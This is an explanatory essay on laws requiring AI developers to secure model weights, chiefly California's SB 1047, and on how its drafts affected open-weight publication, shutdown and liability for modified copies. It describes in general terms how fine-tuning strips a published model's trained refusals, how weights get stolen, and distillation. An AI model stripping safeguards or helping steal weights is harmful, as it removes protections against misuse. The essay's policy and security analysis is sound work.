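# Legal duties to secure AI model weights and the developer's freedom to publish them

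## What does it mean to secure model weights, and to publish them?

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training. Together with a short program they make up the model, so anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, alter it and pass it on. Laws in the European Union and some US states require developers of the most capable models to protect the weights from theft, or to state publicly how they do so. The same developers may generally publish the weights online for anyone to download. Some companies publish strong models, others keep their best ones on their own servers, and Meta currently does both.

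### What the file contains

*What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024), an essay criticising a California AI bill, prints the first ten weights of Meta's Llama 3 70B, beginning with 0.0005, 0.0005, 0.0004. The model has some 70 billion weights in all. The program that uses them is fewer than 300 lines long. It turns each piece of the user's text into a list of numbers, multiplies those lists by the weights many times with small adjustments in between, and produces a final list of numbers that determines the next word. Training uses the same calculation but starts with random weights. The training program compares the model's output with the word that really came next, shifts the weights slightly towards the right answer, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

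Training a model is expensive. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Producing a thousand tokens (fragments of words) with a finished model cost less than half a cent. Both models are old now, but the gap between these costs explains why weights are worth stealing. A thief who copies them avoids paying for the data, chips and research used to produce them. The thief still needs computing power to run the model, as well as its architecture, the plan of how the calculations fit together. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and thinks an attacker might work it out from the weights.

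Running a large model can take less computing power than one might expect. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights that fits on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each.

Most people use AI models through an online service. The company runs the model on its servers and sends back only the answer, so users never receive the weights. Howard uses "deployment" only for running a model inside a product like this, and "release" only for handing over the weights and code. While the weights stay on its servers, the company can screen questions and answers, keep logs, suspend a customer, or replace the model. It loses these controls when someone downloads the weights and runs the model at home.

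Even without the weights, people can copy some of a model's abilities through an online service by training a new model on its answers. RAND lists this technique, called distillation, among the ways to steal a model's abilities. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation. But distillation produces only an imitation, which the copier has to pay to train, while anyone with a copy of the weights has the model itself.

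### Open weights and open source

People often call any downloadable model "open source", as Howard does for simplicity. Open-source software comes with what a recipient needs to study and rebuild it, under a licence that permits use for any purpose. An open-weight release lets anyone download the weights, but its licence may restrict their use, and the developer may withhold the code and training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. Some releases are more complete, such as one Mozilla cites from a Swiss public consortium, which published the weights, data and training code together.

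Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open shows how much an open-weight model can differ from an open-source one. Lambert (2026) reports in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that products using the model must display "Built with Muse", and that companies that deploy it and take in more than $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta. Users must also accept a policy on permitted uses. The terms extend to the model's outputs and to derivative models, which others make by copying or modifying the weights. Lambert expects many people to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only egregious violations. The distinction between open-weight and open-source therefore matters little for questions of misuse, because the weights work just as well for people who ignore the licence.

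### Why publication is final

A developer that takes down a model's download page cannot delete the copies people have already made. Howard notes that because weights are lists of numbers and the code is plain text, there is no technical way to confine a released model to a chosen group. Meta's Muse Spark Open was available from four download platforms on its first day, and seven other companies were already running it for customers. If Meta had changed its mind that evening, it could have asked those companies to stop, but it could not have removed the copies on other people's computers. A developer can correct a dangerous flaw in an online service for every user at once, but with published weights it can only offer a corrected version and hope that people switch.

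RAND excludes published models from its analysis because there is "no longer value in securing specific copies" of them. Theft is as permanent as publication, and by mid-2024 RAND knew of one leading model, and possibly a second, that had leaked permanently.

Publication also gives recipients control over the safeguards. Some safeguards are filters, separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs, and anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. Others are refusals trained into the weights, which more training can undo. Howard's example is a derivative of Qwen 2 72B, a Chinese model whose developers had tuned it to give politically acceptable answers. The original called Taiwan an inseparable part of China. Outside developers retrained it for about 0.03% of the original training time, after which it called Taiwan a sovereign state whose status is in dispute.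 Howard regards this as a benefit for Western users, and it is, but the same technique works whatever the refusals protect. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) raises the same point about cyber and biological capabilities.

Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because users would run it without the company's filters, and it reports strong safeguards in the risk categories it measured. Those results cover the model as published and don't measure how well the safeguards hold up when someone tries to remove them.

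### One model, several files

A product name such as "Muse Spark" covers a family of files. Developers first train a base model, which only predicts the next word. Howard put this stage at more than 99% of the computing in 2024, though the share has probably fallen since, as the later stages have grown. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a narrower task, then turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and declines some of them. Developers may also keep a version without refusals to test what the model could do for someone who had stripped its safeguards. During a long training run, they save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that they don't lose weeks of work in a crash.

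Each of these is a complete set of weights that a thief could run. The version without refusals would be most useful to a criminal, who would not have to retrain the model to remove them. A late checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the finished model.

A developer can publish one file and guard the rest. Lambert thinks that Muse Spark Open is Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, and that this training lowered its score on a widely used index of model ability by about one point. Muse Spark 1.3 was already out when Meta published Muse Spark Open. If he is right, Meta published a variant prepared for release and kept private both version 1.2, which its own services had been running, and version 1.3. In 2024, by contrast, NVIDIA published the Nemotron-4 340B base model along with two fine-tuned versions, one for generating training data and one for ranking it.

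### How developers secure weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software and using stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Strong defenses against some of these attacks do not make up for gaps elsewhere. A company with excellent network security can still lose its model to a disgruntled employee or through a forgotten copy on a poorly protected machine.

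RAND wants developers to start by bringing all copies of the weights together on a small number of monitored systems, and then to limit who can reach them. Its experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Developers can limit access partly through an interface that lets researchers run the model and experiment on it without being able to copy the weights.

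The size of model weights makes them harder to steal. The largest models take up terabytes, so a cap on how fast data can leave the building slows theft. At one megabit per second, a one-terabyte file needs about three months to get out. The experts disagreed about this measure too, with some considering it extremely useful and others thinking it both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Research know-how lacks this protection because, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out, an idea can escape in a brief conversation.

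To guard against insiders, RAND recommends requiring more than one person's approval for sensitive actions, making staff aware that the company monitors their dealings with the weights, and, at the higher security levels, occasionally testing employees' integrity. Physical security means guarded data centres, searches for unauthorised devices and a ban on bringing devices near the machines that hold the weights. Even a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. Another measure, confidential computing, uses special hardware to protect the weights even while the model is running. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked it fourth in importance among the security projects they considered, though several of the paper's authors work for a company that sells AI security services.

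RAND sorts these measures into five cumulative security levels, each defined by the attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication; access only for those who need it |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights only on servers, never on staff computers; monitoring of copies |
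| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Copy-resistant interfaces; approval by several people; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on output; confidential computing; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights; eight independent layers |

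The levels do not specify which protection each model needs. The experts also agreed less about the higher levels. Some believed that SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published a first draft of requirements that they hope will let developers reach that level by 2028 or 2029. They assume an opponent with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. They would keep the weights in enclaves, each inside a single building, on a network with no outside connection. Any transfer too large for an enclave's data limit would have to travel on an encrypted physical device. They concede that this might rule out training one model across several distant sites, which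 would be a problem for companies that build data centres wherever they can find electricity.

### Who publishes in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which have the strongest models on the market, sell access to them online and keep the weights private. The best downloadable models are Chinese. Lambert counted more than twenty Chinese open-weight models that outranked every Western one in October 2026, leaving aside two American models released that week.

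One of the two was Meta's Muse Spark Open. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Meta was withholding the weights of the first Muse Spark and hoped to open later versions. Meta announced a return to open weights in August and published Muse Spark Open in October. A few days before that, it had announced the stronger Muse Wonder, which it keeps closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) gives security and performance as the reasons. Amazon has since overtaken Meta among American publishers of open weights. It released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December (Amazon, 2026).

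Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models by how long ago a closed model reached the best open model's current score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 93 days behind on 3 December, and Ergo 177 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the research group's findings, gives an average lag of around three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The gap is wider in cyber capabilities. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, in October 2026. In August, Semafor reported that Britain's AI safety institute estimated the gap at four to seven months.

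How far open models lag behind closed ones depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. Amazon's figures show a similar split. On DeepSWE, a public programming benchmark, the open Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75.2. On Amazon's own unpublished set of very long tasks, Ergo led the open models with 20.5, while Fable 5.2 scored 72.6. All these comparisons use closed models that the public can buy, and Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

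## Would SB 1047 have stopped developers from publishing weights?

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of very expensive AI models to secure them, test them and take care that they did not contribute to disasters. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and both houses passed it at the end of August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). The final text did not ban open-weight release, but critics argued that it amounted to a ban because developers who publish weights could not meet its conditions. Some of those conditions changed several times in seven months, and people kept attacking or defending wording that had been removed.

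### Which models the bill covered

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", which were those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model produced a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the thresholds for operations but not the dollar amounts, which rose only with inflation.

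No open-weight model of the time reached these figures, so the dispute was about the next generation of models. Understanding AI's July 2024 article *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* notes that Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest Llama 3.1, then the most powerful model with open weights. It puts the cost of 10^26 operations at roughly $100 million.

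The bill's term "covered model derivative" included unmodified copies of a covered model, copies fine-tuned below the threshold for a new covered model, copies altered in other ways, and copies combined with other software. A file that a stranger downloaded and left unchanged was therefore a derivative, which matters for the security clause.

Most of the duties concerned "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the conduct would be a crime when committed by a person, and other comparably serious harms.

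### Securing the weights

SB 1047 would have required the developer to put in place reasonable "administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" before training began, to prevent unauthorised access to the model, misuse of it, and "unsafe post-training modifications". The protections would have had to suit the risks, including the risk from sophisticated and well-funded attackers.

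Publication is hard to describe as unauthorised access, since a developer that posts its weights for download has authorised people to take them. The bill as introduced supports the same reading, because its security clause listed "inadvertent release" among the things to prevent, and publishing a model is deliberate. The final text kept those words only in its definition of a safety incident, which the developer would have had to report within 72 hours.

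The bill's provisions on misuse and modification are harder to reconcile with publishing weights. Using a published model to attack a power grid would still be misuse, even though the developer permitted the download. The bill's definition of post-training modification expressly included fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, and anyone who holds the weights can do both. Ben Brooks, who was head of public policy at Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, made this his main objection in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* (2024). He argued that open developers cannot promise to prevent misuse or modification because they have little control over what others do with their models.

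His argument omits the end of the clause, which limits the protections to "the covered model and all covered model derivatives controlled by the developer". The developer does not control a copy on a stranger's computer. An opponent could answer that "controlled" describes only the derivatives, so the developer must protect the covered model itself wherever it is. The grammar allows this reading, and the definition of a shutdown gives it some support, because there the drafters attached the words about control to the model and to its derivatives separately. *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, keeps the ambiguous word order.

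The definition of a derivative gives the better answer. Even an unmodified copy is a derivative, so the words about control apply to every downloaded copy, and "the covered model" can only mean what the developer still holds. On that reading, the security clause did not prevent developers from publishing weights.

The clause had no end date, and the developer had to re-evaluate its protections every year. Understanding AI nevertheless took it to cover the training period, and an unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* likewise places the duty before and during training. After publishing the weights, the developer would still have had to protect its own copies, but protections only had to be reasonable and appropriate to the risk, and guarding a file that anyone can download achieves very little. The duty would have required more for unreleased checkpoints or an unreleased version without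 refusals.

The early drafts were much harder on open developers. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it on 7 February, had a security clause that required developers to prevent misuse and unsafe modification of a model whether or not they still controlled it. The clause applied until the developer made a "positive safety determination", which required being able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability, even one that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned it. A developer that could make the determination was free of the clause and could publish, but any other had to keep preventing unsafe modification, which is impossible once the weights are online. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended on 16 April, renamed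 the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional, but kept the security clause.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 18 June, proposed abolishing the exemption. Developers had to decide whether a model qualified before they had trained it, which the California Chamber of Commerce called a catch-22. Abolishing the exemption also removed the security duty's end point. The same amendments deleted the passage on theft and inadvertent release and inserted "controlled by the developer".

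### Shutting down copies

The bill also required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". As introduced, this meant stopping the model, including all copies and derivatives, on every computer in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". A generous reader could take "a person" to mean the developer, but literally it meant anyone, including everyone who had downloaded the model. Brooks reported that Llama 3 was downloaded more than eight million times in a month. On the literal reading, a developer that published its weights could not have met the requirement, because it could not shut down other people's copies.

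*Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), as amended on 5 June, counted only copies held by the original developer or by the operator of a large computing cluster. It also made an exception for copies obtained under a licence granted to anyone without negotiation, as most open-weight licences are. The Chamber of Commerce found the exception hard to interpret and "altogether insufficient".

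The committee rewrote the definition again and told the open-source community that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". Its proposed wording did not fully ensure this, because it limited the shutdown of derivatives to those the developer controlled but set no such limit for the covered model itself. The final text applied the limit to both.

After that, the objection no longer had any basis in the bill. In *Guide to SB 1047*, a clause-by-clause reading of the August text, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the result a special exemption for open models. He supported the bill but thought the exemption might be dangerous, because nobody could take back a published model that turned out to need shutting down. Even Brooks, writing on 23 August, attributed the shutdown problem to earlier drafts.

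### Answering for what strangers do

The final text had separate rules for release, in section 22603(b) and (c). Before making a covered model available to the public, a developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to implement safeguards against such harm. The developer could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative "will cause or materially enable a critical harm". The ban also covered "foreseeably public" use, so sending the weights to a limited group might have counted as release if the developer could expect them to spread.

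Because none of these rules contains the words "controlled by the developer", a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights would have had to consider the modified versions other people would make.

Understanding AI described responsibility for altered versions of a model as the real obstacle to publishing weights. Meta probably cannot stop people from removing a published model's refusals through further training. If Meta had to provide assurance for those versions too, the article argued, it might be able to comply only by not publishing. The article discussed the July text of the bill, which required a developer's safety plan to provide "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk.

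The committee had raised much the same doubt in June. Under its own amendments, the original developer stayed responsible for a model until someone fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing needed for a model to be covered. The committee conceded in its analysis, "It is not clear that this is possible." By its figures, which rest partly on a leak, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, while a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on some 200,000, or one for every 65 million in the original training. The committee's remedy was to let regulators revise the threshold, but only from 2027.

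In August Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law. A developer would have had to act as a sensible developer would, knowing that people will modify what it publishes, rather than give an assurance about every derivative. Before publishing, it would probably have had to remove the model's refusals, fine-tune it as an attacker might, and test the result. If the altered model gave no material help towards a critical harm, the developer could have published the weights. Otherwise, refusals would not have been an adequate safeguard, and the developer would have had to remove the capability itself or keep the weights private.

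Zvi accepts that this could burden open models more than closed ones. He thinks it would do so only to the extent that open models are more dangerous, and that a company should not publish a model if doing so would be negligent. His position is coherent, but he concedes the critics' factual point. A company selling online access to the same model keeps controls that an open developer gives up.

The definition of critical harm narrowed the duty somewhat. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model did not cause or materially enable. According to the unsigned summary, judges would likely ask whether the attacker could have done the damage anyway. Zvi goes further, saying a developer has no problem under the bill if other means were available.

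This amounts to a test of marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already possible, but the bill's text did not guarantee that test. The exclusion for public information applied only to sources "other than a covered model or covered model derivative". A developer could not rely on it by showing that a rival's published covered model gave the same answers. It would instead have had to argue that its own release had not materially enabled the harm.

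It was also unclear whether a release's benefits would count. Understanding AI compares models to trucks, which nobody would ban just because a few people turn them into bombs. It doubts that a company could rely on the defense that its model prevented more cyberattacks than it assisted. The change to reasonable care helped here because, as Zvi points out, negligence law weighs costs against benefits. The bill's own list of relevant considerations included the quality of the developer's safety plan, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with the plans of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The list did not mention benefits, but it was not exhaustive, so a court could have considered them as well.

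Only the state's Attorney General could sue under these provisions. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty was up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model just over the bill's cost threshold, those maximums would be about $10 million and $30 million, plus damages. *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that backed the bill, stresses that courts could also issue orders before any harm occurred. This was probably the stronger power over open weights, because an order can stop a planned release but can do little once the weights are public.

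Two smaller provisions would have burdened open developers in particular. The bill voided any contract term that waived liability under it or shifted that liability to users, so the usual disclaimers in open-source licences would not have protected developers from it. Developers would also have had to file a compliance statement every year while the model remained in public use. Because people can go on using published weights indefinitely, the filings might never have ended if those copies counted, though a developer could have argued that only copies under its control did.

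### Tracing a model's actions

Developers would also have had to make it possible to trace a model's actions, and any critical harm that resulted, back to the model. Brooks thought this would require surveillance that is impossible when a model is openly released. He compared it to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write.

The comparison fits the 5 June text better than the final one. The June text would have required the developer to make actions traceable to the model "and any user responsible", but an open developer does not know who its users are. The committee removed the reference to users. The final version would have required only "reasonable care" to ensure attribution "to the extent reasonably possible". Brooks omits both qualifications when he quotes the clause. An open developer would have had to try whatever methods existed for recognising its model's output,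 but would not have had to track the model on other people's computers.

### Regulating deployment instead

Howard wanted the bill to regulate only deployment, the running of a model inside a product, and not publication. He argued that weights do nothing until someone runs them, and that a developer can build safeguards into a system but not into a model, which anybody can retrain for any purpose. If developers had to show that a model was safe before releasing it, they could therefore never release it.

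Howard also found a flaw in the June draft, which defined an "artificial intelligence model" as a system that works out how to produce outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments". A base model only predicts the next word, so he thought the bill might exclude almost every large model. He later added that the committee told him the definition was meant for systems. The final text applied this definition to "artificial intelligence" in general and left "model" undefined, which weakened the loophole he had found but did not adopt his proposal. The duties still applied to anyone making a covered model available to the public.

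Howard's argument works well against a requirement to prove that no one can misuse a model, but less well against the bill's final text, which prohibited release only where the risk of a critical harm was unreasonable. His alternative, a rule on deployment, adds little when a criminal downloads the weights and runs them privately, because the criminal is then the deployer and is already breaking other laws. The developer's decision to publish is the last point at which lawmakers can expect cooperation. Howard accepts that others could always remove the safeguards from open-source software, and that regulation can define illegal behaviour but not control it.

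### How the drafts changed the answer

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) gives the dates of the bill's versions from June onwards. The last row of the table combines the July and August versions. Most of the changes in that row are part of the package described in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on the bill's campaign site.

| Version (2024) | Security clause | Full shutdown | Modified copies and release |
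|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Prevent misuse and unsafe modification until the developer can exclude hazardous capabilities | All copies held by "a person" | No amount of fine-tuning ends a copy's status as a derivative |
| 5 June | Much the same, with "reasonable assurance" as the test for exemption | Copies held by the developer or a cluster operator, with an exception for standard public licences | A copy stops being a derivative after fine-tuning with more than 25% of the original computing; $100 million minimum for covered models |
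| 20 June | Derivatives only if "controlled by the developer"; no end point | Derivatives only if the developer controls them | Cut-off becomes 3 × 10^25 operations; explicit ban on release at unreasonable risk |
| 3 July to 22 August | Protections need only be "reasonable" | The model itself, too, only if the developer controls it | "Reasonable care" replaces "reasonable assurance"; $10 million minimum for fine-tuning; penalties need harm or an imminent threat |

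The June amendments exempted published copies from the security clause and largely from the shutdown clause, but they also made the rule on release stricter. Until then, the bill had required a developer to "refrain from" releasing a dangerous model. The committee worried that this wording required only an effort, so it substituted a plain prohibition.

### Two strangers fine-tune a published model

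Suppose a company publishes a covered model. One stranger spends $5 million on computing to fine-tune it, and another spends $15 million.

Someone who spent $5 million fine-tuning another company's model would have had no duties under the bill, because only a "developer" had duties and that much fine-tuning did not make someone a developer. Both Zvi and the unsigned summary put the threshold at $10 million, and Zvi adds that the original company would have remained responsible for anything below it.

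The August amendments put the $10 million figure into the definitions of both a derivative and a new covered model. Under the literal text, a fine-tuned copy is a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a copy fine-tuned for $5 million is neither a derivative nor a new covered model. This looks like a drafting mistake. The bill required courts to construe it liberally in line with its purposes, so a court would probably have treated the $5 million copy as a derivative.

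The company could not have relied on the mistake in any case. It would have had to take care that the model it published did not "materially enable" a critical harm, and its tests would have had to consider fine-tuning by others. If the stranger removed the refusals and used the model to black out a city, the Attorney General would have asked what the company knew about its model without refusals. The company would have had a good defence if it had tested such a version carefully and found no serious danger, but not if it had tested only the version with refusals intact.

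The second stranger's $15 million of fine-tuning creates a new covered model only if it buys at least 3 × 10^25 operations, because the bill sets that threshold as well as the $10 million one. At Understanding AI's 2024 price, $15 million buys about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, half of what is required. The fine-tuned model is therefore still a derivative, so the second stranger has no duties under the bill either, and the original company remains responsible. At that price, a fine-tuner would become responsible only by spending about $30 million.

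If the price of computing halves, the same $15 million reaches the threshold and the second stranger becomes a developer. That person must secure the new model, be able to shut down the copies they control, write and publish a safety plan, hire an auditor every year, and not release the model if the risk is unreasonable. The security, shutdown and planning duties begin before the fine-tuning. Zvi expected 3 × 10^25 operations to cost less than $10 million by January 2027, after which only the dollar figure would have determined whether someone fine-tuning a model became a developer. The original company would still have had some responsibility, since its own safety plan had to address the chance that someone would use its model to create another dangerous covered model.

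### Verdict on the final text

The final version of SB 1047 would not have stopped developers from publishing weights in general. Brooks was wrong about the security clause, which, like the shutdown clause, did not cover copies outside the developer's control. The bill would have placed no duties on developers publishing a model that cost less than $100 million to train. Developers could have published the weights of a more expensive model after testing modified versions and finding no unreasonable risk of a critical harm, but they would have faced annual audits and some legal uncertainty.

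The bill would, however, have made it illegal to publish a covered model that strangers could cheaply turn into a serious weapon, even if the same company could lawfully have sold filtered access to it. Understanding AI was right that derivatives were the obstacle, though the August amendments made that obstacle smaller than the article had suggested. In June 2024 the committee thought it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm, so the prohibition might have blocked nothing at first. It would have blocked more releases as models became more capable, unless developers found safeguards that survive fine-tuning.

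## Why did open-source developers oppose SB 1047?

Open-source developers opposed SB 1047 mainly because they feared being held responsible for what other people did with the models they published. Many also believed the bill would force them to build in a "kill switch". Few objected to the duty to secure weights, and among the prominent critics only Brooks, formerly of Stability AI, made it his main complaint. Some critics attacked wording that the legislature had already deleted or would delete within weeks.

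### Who the opponents were

Trade groups for the largest technology companies opposed the bill from February, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, and start-ups became more vocal around May, when the state Senate passed it 32 to 1. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) describes letters from Meta and Google, and one from the start-up incubator Y Combinator signed by more than 130 founders. In late August, Fortune (2024) reported that eight members of Congress had urged Newsom to veto the bill. VentureBeat reported that Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, publicly rebuked the bill's supporters after the bill passed.

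Only some of these opponents, including Meta and the non-profit research group EleutherAI, published models. By August, people had downloaded Meta's Llama models more than 300 million times. Hugging Face runs the best-known site for sharing weights, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, including open-source developers. But Google and OpenAI, which kept their strongest models closed, also opposed the bill, so concern for open release cannot explain all of the opposition. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, reports that OpenAI argued national security risks were a matter for the federal government.

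### Responsibility for other people's use

Andrew Ng, a machine learning pioneer and one of the bill's most persistent critics, compared AI models to electric motors in *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California’s Proposed AI Law is Bad for Everyone* (2024). A motor can drive a blender or a guided bomb, he wrote, and a law that made motor makers liable for the bombs would deprive people of blenders too. Like Howard, he wanted lawmakers to regulate applications. He added that nobody had found a way to stop fine-tuning from removing an open model's refusals, but that users could also trick closed models into giving harmful answers.

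On 6 August, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in Fortune that no developer can predict every use of its model, so liability for misuse would make developers "pull back and act defensively" (Li, 2024). The next day Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener that small companies can use advanced models because larger ones publish them. If the original developer has to pay for misuse downstream, she argued, it will naturally stop publishing.

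Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener on 8 August. They pointed out that the maker of a word processor cannot give an assurance that nobody will use it to type a ransom note. They asked him to define "reasonable assurance" more precisely, and to reconsider requiring developers to name tests that would show that derivative models are safe.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to Li that a ransom note falls far short of the bill's critical harms. He noted that the bill asked developers only to take reasonable precautions against a few kinds of disaster, not to foresee every use. Still, the critics had found a real difficulty in making developers responsible for altered versions of their models. Understanding AI expected company lawyers to choose the safest reading of an unclear law, which for Meta would mean not publishing any model above the threshold.

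Wiener (2024) answered in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, a letter of 1 July, that this liability already existed. He wrote that anyone harmed by a model of any size could sue its developer under ordinary tort law, whereas only the Attorney General could sue under SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August that contracts between developers and users usually block negligence claims for purely economic loss, and that the bill would add audits, paperwork and heavy penalties.

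The firm was right that the duties and penalties were new. The argument about contracts is weaker, because someone injured in an attack on a power grid has no contract with the company whose model the attacker used. Wiener understated the bill's reach when he wrote that the Attorney General could sue only after a catastrophe. In May he had acknowledged that the Attorney General could go to court to stop a release that posed an imminent threat.

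### The kill switch

Li wrote that people would hesitate to build on open models if they feared that "the programs they download and build on will be deleted". Lofgren thought no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could shut down. This worry applies more to online services than to published weights, because a company that sells access to a model can already switch it off, and a start-up can avoid that risk by running a downloaded copy.

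Wiener denied throughout that the shutdown duty covered published copies. When he said so on 20 May in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (Wiener, 2024), the bill's wording did not clearly support him. By 1 July he thought the June amendments had made the point "crystal clear", but Andreessen Horowitz noticed that they still left a gap for the covered model itself, which the final text closed.

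Li's article and Lofgren's letter both came after the June amendments, and neither mentions the limit. On 11 August, Wiener (2024) told Lofgren in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that she had described the provision inaccurately. The objection continued after the text was final, while the bill awaited Newsom's decision. In Stanford Law School's interview *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, from those weeks, the law professor Mark Lemley said that companies releasing open-source code could not ensure that an off switch would work after others had changed the code. He granted that the amendments had reduced the harm, but by then the bill did not require an off switch in other people's copies.

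### Perjury and the new regulator

Until mid-August, the bill would have required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Y Combinator claimed in a letter that developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener called this a scare tactic, because perjury requires a knowingly false statement. Andreessen Horowitz accepted that a mistake is not perjury, but objected that company officers would have to swear to guesses about the size and likelihood of disasters. The firm expected lawyers to advise listing every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates useless to the state.

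A new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, would have received the certificates. Ng thought its small board would be an easy target for lobbyists, and he disliked its power to charge fees and to change how much fine-tuning brought a developer under the bill. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, by contrast, wanted the regulator to be required to update the thresholds regularly, so that models would drop out of the bill as they became ordinary and proved harmless.

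Wiener counted a committee meant to help open-source developers among the bill's protections. Andreessen Horowitz feared that the committee's guidelines would become extra rules for open models alone, since courts often consult official guidelines when deciding what is reasonable.

The 15 August amendments removed the Division and the perjury penalty. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, they moved the power to change the computing thresholds to an existing state agency, so they only partly addressed the complaint about that power.

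### The security duty

*California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (Ng, 2024) quoted the security clause and asked how a developer could know which protections were "appropriate" when leading researchers disagreed. Ng worried most that developers would have to certify, under penalty of perjury, that they complied with such a vague standard. His quotation also replaced the bill's phrase "controlled by the developer" with an ellipsis, and Brooks left out the same phrase.

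Andreessen Horowitz mentioned cybersecurity once, in a list of costly obligations. Li, Lofgren and the three organisations led by Mozilla did not mention it. Developers probably had less reason to resist the cybersecurity duty, because guarding weights protects a company's own investment until it publishes them. But the clause covered misuse and unsafe modification as well as theft, and some of those who complained about misuse in general may have had it in mind.

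### Objections and amendments

Some critics relied on old drafts of the bill. On 9 August, CalChamber (2024), the news service of the California Chamber of Commerce, said developers would have to make a "positive safety determination" before training. Wiener had renamed that provision in April, and the Assembly had removed it in June.

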